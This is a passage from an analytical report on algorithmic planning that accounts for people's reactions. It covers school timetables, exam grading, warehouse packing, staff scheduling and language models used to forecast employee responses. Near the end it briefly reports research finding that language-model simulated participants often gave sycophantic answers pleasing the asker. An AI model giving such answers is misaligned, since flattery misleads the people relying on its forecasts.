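The evidence about families' reactions is less clear. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff found majority approval. But *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster analysing the survey, had only 6,304 responses, 531 of them blank on the satisfaction question, so 28,000 may be the number of people invited. Satisfaction averaged 3.26 out of 5, just above neutral, and 2.98 among African American families. Parents whose school got their first-choice time averaged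 4.09, and those whose school got their third choice averaged 1.84. San Francisco had dissatisfied parents too, but they did not stop the plan.

### Why two cities are not an experiment

It is tempting to credit the interactive method for the difference, but several other things also differed.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Teaching when the timetable appeared | In person | Online, before a planned return |
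| Earliest start in the new timetable | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Time between announcement and start | About nine months | About 12 weeks |
| What officials could explore | Trade-offs that researchers calculated for them | Schedules they generated themselves |

Even without the spreadsheet, San Francisco might have met less resistance than Boston. Its officials could cite the law when asked why start times had to change, while Massachusetts legislators were still proposing a similar law in 2025, *An Act relative to school start times*. The pandemic had also disrupted families' routines, so the new start times in August 2021 replaced a schedule that many had not followed for over a year.

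Short notice does not explain the protest in Boston. Critics there complained that the change was sudden, but SFUSD (2021) gave much shorter notice, announcing its new schedules on 25 May for a return to classrooms on 16 August.

It is also unclear who used the tool. Drossman and colleagues say that principals and parents could explore the options, while INFORMS and UVA Darden describe district leaders and policymakers doing so. If only officials used it, the method helped them avoid proposals that families would hate, and San Francisco is not evidence that families accept a plan because they had a say in it. Separating the effect of better proposals from the effect of having a say would require comparing districts with similar laws and bus systems, some that let parents use the tool and some that restricted it to officials.

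Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that people would have considered Boston's new school timetable better on the whole if they had understood its goals. Nobody tested this before the plan collapsed. Goodman concedes that too many families might have found the change unacceptable no matter how well the district explained it.

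### Bus routes, exam grades and vaccines

Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, had too few school bus drivers in 2023. *Don't throw technology at it* (Hurst, 2023) reports that the school district paid $265,000 to AlphaRoute, which advertises its connections to MIT. The number of routes fell from 730 to 600. *AI bus route fail* (2023) notes that this cut should make the average route over 15% longer, and some routes much longer than that. If the same number of children rode, each route had to carry about 22% more children on average. On the first day of school in August, some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., and the district closed its schools for more than a week.

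Jefferson County's buses ran late because the plan left too little slack for small children boarding slowly and drivers learning new routes. Parents were furious, but the buses would have run late even if every family had cooperated, so the failure was a direct effect of the plan rather than a result of people's reactions to it. The county also removed about 18% of its routes at once. The MIT program had found a similar saving in Boston's bus fleet, but Boston took less than half of it in the first year. Jefferson County had so few drivers that it may not have been able to make its cut gradually.

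After exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades. Ofqual mainly wanted to keep the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject. For most classes, the algorithm used only the ranking. It took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. An excellent student at a school with a poor record could therefore miss a top grade because nobody there had achieved one before. In small classes the teachers' predicted grades counted for more, which tended to help private schools.

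Ofqual's algorithm set about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places, lower than teachers had proposed. Ofqual had held a public consultation in the spring, but as in Boston, people could respond only to principles. Students saw their grades on 13 August and protested. Four days later the government backed down and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. The share of A-levels with one of the top two grades rose to about 38%, from about a quarter the year before. Almost every student affected gained from the reversal. It disadvantaged people from other years, who would compete with inflated grades, but they had little reason to protest in August 2020.

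At Stanford's hospitals in December 2020, a simple scoring formula ranked staff for the first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. It gave points for age and for how common infection was in a person's job or department. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, made the first list, although many treated Covid patients. Residents are mostly young, and they had no fixed location to earn points for because they rotate between departments. They protested, and Stanford apologized and revised the plan. The formula did not directly measure contact with patients. The residents knew this was the problem, and the hospital could correct it within days. Cleaners with similar exposure might have found it harder to get the same attention.

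### Whether a predicted protest should count against a plan

Even if a model had correctly predicted Boston's petition and packed meetings, one could argue that the district should have ignored the prediction. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protesters in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school system. The families who were happy with the new times probably paid less attention. Ito had originally joined the critics but came to think the picture was more complicated. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when a district changes times school by school, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. A plan designed to avoid protest could favour the same schools.

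This is the problem of *unequal voice*. The number of complaints depends on how many people a decision harms and how likely each is to complain. For example, one of two schools with 300 families each might have to start at 7:15. At the first, the early start would seriously harm 60 families, and 30 would complain. At the second, it would seriously harm 150, but only 15 would complain, because the others work shifts or don't expect anyone to listen.

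| School that starts at 7:15 | Families seriously harmed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 |
| Second | 150 | 15 |

An optimizer that minimized complaints would give the second school the early start, which harms more than twice as many families. Training it on more records of past protests would not help, because those records contain the same bias. Surveys are only a partial solution. In Boston, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates on the start-time survey.

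The opposite argument is that protest can reveal real harms. Well-off parents may have led the opposition, but the problems they raised, such as after-school care and very early mornings, affected other families too. Parents and teachers in Mattapan, a neighbourhood far from the wealthier parts of the city, also objected when their school faced a two-hour move in the other direction. Civil rights groups opposed the plan on behalf of families it was supposed to help. If the district had dismissed the predicted protest as well-off parents defending their privilege, it would have dismissed these other objections too.

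Protest can also prevent a plan from delivering any of its benefits. Boston's plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and saved $12 million a year, but protest defeated it. Suppose a plan that saved that much had a 10% chance of surviving, while a milder one that saved $5 million a year had a 60% chance. The milder plan would save $3 million a year on average, compared with $1.2 million for the ambitious one. But if districts always reason this way, families who can credibly threaten to protest will get their way without protesting.

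A forecast of families' reactions is more useful for finding out who expects to be harmed and why. The district could then add that harm to the objective, counting each family's hardship equally whether or not the family would complain. That would probably have changed Boston's plan, because a 7:15 start is hard on a five-year-old in any neighbourhood. It would not have protected some families' convenient start times just because those families complained loudly. The district should estimate the chance of defeat separately, and use it more to decide how quickly to make a change than to decide whom the change benefits. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time should change by more than an hour a year. Under that rule, the move from 9:30 to 7:15 would have taken three years. Families would have had time to rearrange their lives, though children at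 schools with bad times would have waited longer for better ones.

The size of a protest would be hard to forecast because it can depend on who joins first, as threshold models show. The MIT researchers had survey data from thousands of parents but were still unprepared for the scale of the response.

### Successes that nobody writes up

Case reports are useful for learning how a plan can fail, but not for estimating how often plans fail, because plans that meet protest are more likely to be written about. Suppose that 100 districts adopt scheduling software and 10 face serious protest. If journalists write about all 10 and researchers write about two of the other 90, protest appears in 10 of the 12 published cases, or 83%, when the true rate is 10%.

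A few months before the start-time protests, the Boston district took 50 buses off the road by using routes that the same MIT team had designed. The district kept using the routing software after it withdrew the timetable, but this success now gets little attention compared with the controversy. Journals also publish few accounts of software in use. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal that published the San Francisco paper, counts 15 theoretical papers in the issue but only one implementation and one case study.

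Different people also tend to write about the two kinds of case. The published account of San Francisco comes mainly from the researchers who built the tool, while the accounts of Boston come from reporters, campaigners and a law professor as well as the researchers. The San Francisco case might look less harmonious if as many outsiders had studied it.

A lack of protest doesn't prove that a plan worked, either. Boston had earlier introduced an algorithm for assigning pupils to schools, partly to shorten their journeys. Boston magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found* describes an evaluation which found that journeys had become shorter, but where children lived still largely determined whether they could get into a good school. This inequality is harder for parents to notice than a school day that will start at 7:15, because someone has to collect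 data on different neighbourhoods and compare them to see it.

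## Building worker behaviour into the optimizer

Boston's school district could have included a penalty for disruption in its timetable program, but it had no estimate of how strongly families would react to a given change. Such estimates are much easier to make for small reactions that happen many times a day. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied one such reaction in Alibaba's warehouses, where packers sometimes used a larger box than the software had assigned.

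### Alibaba's packers and the larger box

The software chose the box and packing sequence for each order to minimize wasted space. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might notice that an item is bulkier than its listed size. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples. A computer can find an arrangement in which 11 items only just fit, but a person may try for a minute to reproduce it, then reach for a bigger box.

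Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For these "targeted" packages, their new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start.

Larger boxes use more cardboard, so prescribing one makes sense only where the packer is fairly likely to switch to it anyway. Suppose the larger box costs 3 cents more, and a packer who switches loses time worth 12 cents. If 30% of packers would switch, prescribing the small box adds an average of 4.5 cents (30% of the 15 cents in time and cardboard), while prescribing the large one adds 3 cents. The two choices cost the same if 20% would switch, and if only 5% would, the small box adds less than a cent and is the better choice.

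Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The published paper reports that, among targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved is more informative, because prescribing bigger boxes would probably reduce switches to even bigger ones even if it didn't help anyone pack faster.

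The gain for a whole warehouse would be smaller than 4.5%. If one package in ten were targeted, and targeted packages took as long as the others, total packing time would fall by less than 0.5%. That can still save a company of Alibaba's size a lot of money. Miller, writing before the final version of the paper, estimated the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

The experiment is the clearest working example of an optimizer that accounts for how people will carry out its plans, but the optimizer predicts only when individual workers will depart from instructions. Its predictions don't measure morale, because a contented packer and one who is about to resign may both use a bigger box when 11 items won't fit.

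It also matters whether the people who depart from instructions tend to be right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most made overrides that were no better than random. A packer finds out within seconds whether the items fit, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. Amazon's warehouse managers, who overrode staffing software, probably get better feedback than the judge but worse than the packer. A company that adjusts its software to suit every override could therefore build people's mistakes into it.

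### An objective with reactions in it

The same approach can be applied to other reactions in four steps. The employer estimates how a reaction depends on the decision, adds the reaction's cost to the objective or caps the reaction, tests the new program on a small scale, and retrains it on the results. The program then chooses the schedule *x* that minimizes

*D*(*x*) + *p*₁*r*₁(*x*) + *p*₂*r*₂(*x*) + …

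on the condition that *r*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *c*ⱼ for every reaction *j* that has a cap.

*D*(*x*) is the schedule's direct cost, such as wages. Each *r*(*x*) is the expected amount of one reaction under that schedule, such as the number of quits or sick days in a month. Each *p* is the cost of one unit of that reaction, and each *c* is the maximum amount the employer will allow. A reaction can have a price, a cap or both.

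In the shop that switched to on-call shifts, a program with this objective and the right number of quits for each schedule would have kept the fixed shifts, which were $4,000 a month cheaper. The shop's original software put the same price on quits but treated *r*(*x*) as constant.

Estimating *r*(*x*) is a different task from predicting who will leave. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) presents a model that accounts for how quitting spreads between employees, which recruiters could use to find people who may be ready to move. But suppose one employee has a 60% chance of quitting under any rota because her family is moving away, while another has a 10% chance under fixed shifts and a 30% chance under on-call shifts. A turnover model would rank the first employee as the greater risk, but only the second employee's risk depends on the choice of rota. Similarly, Rambjer (2025) argues that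 even an algorithm that perfectly predicted the risk of long unemployment could assign unemployed people to job programmes badly, because the people at highest risk are not always those whom a programme helps most.

A random trial in a few shops can supply the missing estimate, and retraining then keeps it current. But an employer should leave some shops on the alternative schedule during retraining. Otherwise the new records will cover only the schedule in use, and the program may settle on a schedule that is performatively stable but more expensive than the alternative.

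### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent planning models include turnover without linking it to working conditions. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of (s, S) hiring policies in workforce planning*, consider an employer that pays salaries, a fixed cost for each round of recruitment, a cost for each new hire and a penalty for being short-staffed. They prove that the cheapest policy has two thresholds. When staff numbers fall below *s*, the employer hires enough people to reach *S*, and otherwise it hires nobody. A shop with thresholds of 90 and 100, for example, would wait until it had 89 staff and then hire 11. Each person's chance of resigning is an input to the model that may vary over time but doesn't depend on the rota. An employer can therefore use the model to find the cheapest way to replace people, but not to check whether a better rota would cost less.

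Chen and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Green and colleagues, which found that nurses were more likely to be absent when they expected a heavy workload. This reaction does depend on the decision, so a hospital that removed one nurse from a busy shift might also lose part of another nurse's time to absence.

One of the most detailed models of strain is for bank call centres. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates each employee's depression, activation, anxiety, concentration and endurance from a psychological test and 19 other factors, including recent working hours but also sleep, commuting time, body mass index and income tax. In the model, these estimates determine how quickly an employee gets up to speed, how long they stay at their best and how fast they then tire.

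The program plans 90 days of work, and its objective counts only delayed and cancelled customer requests. Stress therefore worsens a schedule's score only if it slows people enough to keep customers waiting. If an employee's depression rises from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale, their best performance falls from 80% to 60% of their skill level. On a quiet day, that might not delay any calls, and the schedule's score would stay the same. A separate constraint rules out any schedule that the model predicts will cause severe impairment.

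Zheng and colleagues tested the stress model on 102 samples. It explained 77% of the variation in how long people stayed at their best but only 9% of the variation in how quickly their performance then declined. Predicting that decline matters most for a scheduler trying to avoid overworking people. The researchers then compared scheduling methods on five cases from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, with 327 to 442 employees each. They simulated both the calls and the employees' performance, so the results don't show how real staff would respond to the schedules.

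Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) designed HCRide, a ride-hailing dispatcher that minimizes passengers' waiting times and unfair differences between them, while capping the share of orders that take drivers to areas they don't like. In Shenzhen, a simple benchmark dispatcher sent drivers to such areas on 18.21% of orders. With the cap set at 15%, HCRide reduced the share to about 14.7%, and passengers' average wait was 5.5% shorter than under the benchmark.

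However, Jiang and colleagues inferred what drivers like from the areas they had visited most, so a driver whom the old software had often sent to the airport could count as liking it. They also tested HCRide on past orders from Shenzhen and New York, so no driver could log off or complain. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) does let the couriers in its simulator reject orders. The simulator uses real orders from Meituan, but the rejections follow a formula from earlier research.

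Fatigue is easier to observe than preferences. The 2025 review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes an assembly system that tracks a worker's movements and estimates fatigue from the energy they use. When fatigue passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to a robot and returns them once the worker has recovered. The system can learn from its mistakes within a shift, but motion tracking would not detect a worker who resents it.

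Other optimizers represent people much as they represent machines. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), a program sends containers of goods to stations run by people or robots. It describes both kinds of station by the length of their queues and penalizes queues that grow too long. The program would not be able to distinguish a tired person from a faulty robot if their queues were equally long.

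An accurate model of workers' reactions may not benefit the workers, because a platform that knows a courier will accept $6 has no commercial reason to offer $7. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) estimates whether gig workers will accept an offer, so that a platform can attract enough of them without "overcompensation". The method beat rule-based pay by up to 20% when workers preferred certain locations. The paper leaves fairness to future research.

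### Why the data are poor

Alibaba's packers usually depart from instructions on 5.8% of packages. At that rate, the 782,360 packages in the experiment would include about 45,000 departures, each visible as soon as the packer chose a box. Few employers have comparable records of resignations or lost trust.

One reason is that workers may quit months after the change that made them want to leave. Suppose a shop introduces on-call shifts in March and returns to fixed shifts in May, and the people who began looking for new jobs in March leave in June. Software that matches each month's quits to that month's rota will attribute the June resignations to the fixed shifts.

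Managers also don't choose schedules at random. Suppose new staff quit at a rate of 10% a month and experienced staff at 2%, whatever their schedule. A manager assigns 80 new and 20 experienced staff to on-call shifts, and 20 new and 80 experienced staff to fixed shifts. On average, 8.4 people a month quit from the on-call group and 3.6 from the fixed group. In the records, on-call shifts appear to more than double quitting, although they have no effect on it. If managers instead gave on-call shifts to their most loyal staff, a real effect might not show up in the records.

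People who quit also drop out of the data. Suppose 40 of a shop's 100 staff can't cope with short notice. Each time the shop shortens its notice, half of those remaining from the 40 quit, and the shop replaces them with people who can cope. Twenty people leave after the first change, ten after the second and five after the third. The records would make it look as if staff get used to short notice, so a model trained on them would underestimate resignations at the next shop. Detailed personal histories could help correct this, but Chen and colleagues point out that they are hard to obtain, sensitive and expensive to maintain.

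Protest is even harder to learn from because it is rare. Suppose a company makes 1,000 schedule changes, and 20 of them lead to protest. Its detector has 90% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm for 90% of the changes that lead to protest, and 90% specificity, so it stays silent for 90% of the changes that don't.

| | Protest | No protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |

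Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. A manager who cancelled every change that set off an alarm would cancel 98 harmless ones. Predicting that no change would cause protest would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector, but would miss every protest.

The detector is still useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort. The chance of protest is 16% after an alarm, compared with 2% overall, which may justify an hour's conversation with the staff concerned. Higher specificity would help most. At 99%, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 98, and nearly two thirds of alarms would be correct.

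The company would also struggle to measure how good its detector was. If the detector caught 18 of 20 real protests, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If a manager improved the schedule after an alarm and no protest followed, the records would show a false alarm. Retraining on those records would make the detector less likely to warn about the next similar case. The company could generate more examples with simulated respondents, but it would still need records of real reactions to check them.

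### Whether trust can have a price

An employer can estimate the cost of a resignation from what it spends to recruit and train a replacement, but lost trust has no direct expense like this. The employer could price only the consequences of lost trust, such as extra resignations, sick days and mistakes. That avoids counting the same loss twice, but it omits consequences that the employer can't measure or that appear years later, as Firestone's tyre failures did.

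Another option is to set a weight by hand. *MAPLE* (2026) includes a test problem in which a program must plan a week's shifts for 38 nurses while its instructions keep changing. One instruction is to increase the fairness penalty by 8 because fairness has become more important after a staff survey. A survey can show that nurses want fairer shifts, but it is unclear how their answers would lead to 8 rather than 2 or 20. The choice matters because *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) found that different weights produced different schedules. It lists calibrated weights among the things a real hospital would need before using its method.

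An employer could set a more meaningful cost for short-notice shifts in the optimizer by offering a bonus for them and seeing how large it has to be before enough people volunteer. If $30 is enough, the optimizer can count each such shift as a $30 cost, which the employer pays to the staff who work it. But people who badly need money will volunteer for less, so the optimizer would count the same disruption as a lower cost in a poorer workforce.

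Even a poor estimate of what advance notice is worth to staff may protect that notice better than no estimate, because an optimizer disregards anything that has neither a price nor a cap, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

The argument against this is that trust doesn't behave like something an employer can buy and sell in units. Staff may willingly accept a late change after a flood but resent the same change after a promise that there would be no more of them. A broken promise can also affect people who weren't party to it. In *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026), contractors who join a platform early accept little work or low pay because seniority will give them priority later. New contractors would soon stop believing a platform that broke this promise whenever the immediate gain exceeded a set penalty. The loss from the first breach would include all the future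 work that those contractors refused to do in return for promised priority. A platform that had always kept its word couldn't estimate that loss from its past records.

### What a cap does better than a penalty

Suppose a scheduling program counts a $50 penalty for every shift it changes at short notice. It will make every change that saves more than $50, which might mean two changes in a normal week and 30 in the week before Christmas, when staff may mind them most. A cap of five changes a week would hold in both weeks, but the savings the program gives up to stay within it would vary.

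Caps and penalties are closely related mathematically. To enforce its cap, HCRide converts it into a penalty, whose size is called a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty should grow while the dispatcher exceeds the cap and shrink when the dispatcher is below it. In a scheduling program that minimized cost, the final multiplier would be roughly the amount saved by allowing one more unit of disruption. If that were $300 per short-notice change, managers could decide openly whether the saving justified another change, without first having to put a price on trust.

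Caps can also deal with uncertainty. *Gig-work Management System with Chance-Constraints Verification Algorithm* (2025) sets hours and wages using a model of how likely workers are to accept a task. A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability. For example, an employer might need eight people for a shift and invite ten. If each has an 80% chance of accepting at the offered wage, eight will accept on average, but the shift will be short-staffed about a third of the time. A constraint that required enough staff at least 90% of the time would rule out that wage. It would allow a wage at which each person had a 90% chance of accepting, because the shift would then be fully staffed 93% of the time.

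A badly designed cap can still permit a lot of harm. It doesn't reward an optimizer for staying well below the limit, and HCRide's 14.7% was just under its limit of 15%. HCRide also applies its cap to all drivers together. If 100 drivers take 20 orders each, a 15% cap allows 300 unwanted trips. Every driver could get three of them, or 15 drivers could get only unwanted trips. A limit for each driver would prevent the second outcome. Any strict cap may also become impossible to meet, for instance when half the staff have flu, so somebody needs the authority to suspend it.

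When data are poor, a limit on the decision itself is more reliable than a limit on a predicted reaction. A cap on predicted resignations is only as reliable as the prediction, while a rule against changing shifts with less than seven days' notice requires no model of how people will react. Staff can check whether the employer has followed the rule, and it stays the same even if the software later estimates that they mind short notice less than before.

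## Language models as forecasters of human reactions

Few employers have recorded enough resignations, let alone protests, to train a reliable model of their own. A language model has an advantage because it has already been trained on a huge amount of text about how people behave, including research on work and complaints about managers. An employer can describe a planned change to such a model and ask how staff will react. The best models now forecast the results of many experiments to within a small error, but no comparable test seems to exist for employees' reactions to new schedules, monitoring or layoffs.

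### Four ways to get a forecast

Switching to on-call shifts raised quits at the hypothetical shop with 100 staff from three a month to seven. Before the switch, the owner could have asked a language model for a forecast in several ways. The simplest is *direct prediction*, in which the owner describes the shop and the new rota and asks how many people will quit each month, preferably with a range as well as a single number.

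The owner could also create *simulated respondents* by asking the model to answer as particular people would. For example, the model might be asked whether a 34-year-old cashier with two children would look for another job. The owner asks this question for 100 such profiles, once under fixed shifts and once under on-call shifts. The difference between the two sets of answers is the predicted effect.

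Asking simulated people separately leaves out any influence that staff have on one another, so some researchers let them talk before they decide. In *Simulating Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making with Generative Agents in Urban Planning* (2024), a simulated government presents several proposals, and each agent receives the others' opinions before scoring every proposal from 0 to 10. The researchers also ran a version without the discussion to see what difference it made.

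Researchers *fine-tune* a language model by training it further on records of what people did or answered, then use it to make predictions or run simulations.

A language model's prediction of how people will behave can differ sharply from what happens when the same model simulates those people. *Automated Social Science* (2024) ran four experiments, including an auction, on participants simulated by a language model, then asked the same model to predict the results. On average, the effects it predicted were 13.2 times larger than those in the simulations.

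### Survey experiments and interviewed people

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. Experiments of this kind typically show people different messages and compare their answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated respondents who had seen each message. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

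A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects, and so rank them well, but still get their size wrong. In a comment on the final version of the survey-experiment study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the economist Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. Suppose that two rotas would cause four and two extra quits a month, and a model predicts eight and four. The model ranks the rotas correctly, but with the shop's break-even point of three extra quits, the owner would reject both, although the second is profitable. Halving every forecast would fix this only if the exaggeration were always about the same. Averaging in human judgement may be safer, because combined forecasts from people and the model beat either alone.

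Survey experiments also record what people say, and saying that a new rota is unacceptable takes less effort than finding another job.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate specific people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to predict each person's answers.

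| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was hardly better than no information about the person, so a simulation of the shop owner's 34-year-old cashier would probably answer much like a simulation of any other employee. Interviews helped a lot, and even a random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1%. An employer could therefore improve its simulations with fairly short interviews, if staff would speak candidly to software their employer had commissioned.

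The extra information did not help with choices that involved real money. Participants played five short games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from simulations with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.

### Models trained on behaviour

If ordinary language models describe people better than they predict them, training on recorded behaviour might improve their predictions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. They later wrote that the model could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim has drawn pointed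 criticism.

Much of this criticism is about whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs can't show that a system works the way people do. The mechanism matters when a change is unlike anything in the training data, as in Lucas's objection to economic forecasts, though an employer may not otherwise care why a forecast is right. Employees can also consult colleagues or quit their jobs, options that volunteers choosing between two gambles in a laboratory don't have.

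In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a broader set of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the real distribution of answers in studies left out of the training data. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new questions, although those studies were similar in kind to the ones used for training.

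Training can't replace information about the people concerned. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demographic profiles alone, its accuracy on the General Social Survey was 62.2%, far below the 75.2% it reached with interviews and survey answers. In the money games, the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer. A model trained for workplaces would need records of many schedule changes, pay cuts and layoffs and of what staff did next, which employers rarely share.

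### Forecasts of field results

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It struggled with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, so it may also struggle to predict whether staff will find a decision fair. The experiments came from well-known publications, so its training data might have included some of the results.

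A test from November 2026 deals with that problem. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered in advance and asked them to predict each effect, with a range. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their *training cut-off*, the date at which their knowledge ends. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the test covered 862 questions from 21 papers.

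Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and the average error was 0.098. Its mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The earlier exaggeration had mostly disappeared. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors.

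These errors are small by the standards of economics but could still be too large for the shop. If 3% of staff quit in a month, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is about 17 percentage points. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is then 0.9 quits a month among 100 staff, and an error of 0.098 is 1.7. On-call shifts cause four extra quits and the break-even point is three, so a typical error would be nearly enough to reverse the right decision. Some of the measured error is sampling noise in the experiments. Even so, an owner with a forecast this close to break-even would do better to run a trial.

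The topics of the experiments are a bigger limitation. They include school phone bans, AI tutoring, help for job seekers and news subscriptions. The closest to a management decision is probably a study of non-monetary incentives and payment framing for crowdworkers. None of the papers tested layoffs, new schedules or monitoring. Vivalt excluded a study of union support because a seminar abstract had already disclosed some of its findings. Forecasts also tended to be better when the researchers had written longer descriptions, and a manager's note about a new rota is likely to be much shorter than a research plan.

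*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) proposes that a company simulate its own employees before it makes a change. Each consenting employee would have a simulated counterpart based on personnel records, psychological questionnaires and perhaps calendar data. The counterpart's mood and behaviour would develop over successive working days. The company could try three ways of introducing a new tool on the same simulated workforce, which it can't do with the real one.

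Vaid and Whillans write that no method yet exists for predicting how individual employees will respond to such changes over time, and their article reports no results for the method they propose. They also warn that if employees who trust management are more likely to consent to take part, the simulated workforce will be more trusting than the real one, and the company may adopt policies that fail with everyone else. They want the system designed so that its output can't be used in performance reviews or disciplinary decisions, and they recommend running real pilots after the simulation.

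### How simulated staff differ from real staff

Simulated people vary too little. When Park and colleagues used demographic profiles, the simulated answers were only 70% as spread out as real participants' answers, and with interviews and survey answers they were 87% as spread out. This matters most for reactions limited to the unhappiest people. Suppose 1,000 employees have resentment scores that average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and anyone above 90 quits. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23 people quit. With 70% of the real spread, the simulation predicts two, and with 87% it predicts 11, even though the average is exactly right in both cases. The problem is worse in threshold models, because the first person to walk out is by definition unusual.

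Simulated participants can also be too reasonable. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which they often gave sycophantic answers, meaning ones that please whoever is asking. In the money games, Park and colleagues found that their simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most. The call-centre staff whose refunds rose after a pay cut did the opposite and lost commission.

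Workers react differently to the same decision, and language models often miss these differences. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. An example of an interaction is newer call-centre staff quitting in greater numbers than long-serving ones. A model that predicted the average rise in quits but not who would leave would do little to help the company keep them.

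The evidence is weakest on collective action. The best-known simulation of an interacting community, *Generative Agents* (2023), had 100 people judge how believable the agents' answers were, but a strike can be believable without being likely. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates workers who must respond to the spread of AI with one of four words: Resist, Migrate, Upgrade or Exit. "Resist" could mean anything from grumbling to a strike, so an employer could not learn from the simulation which to expect.

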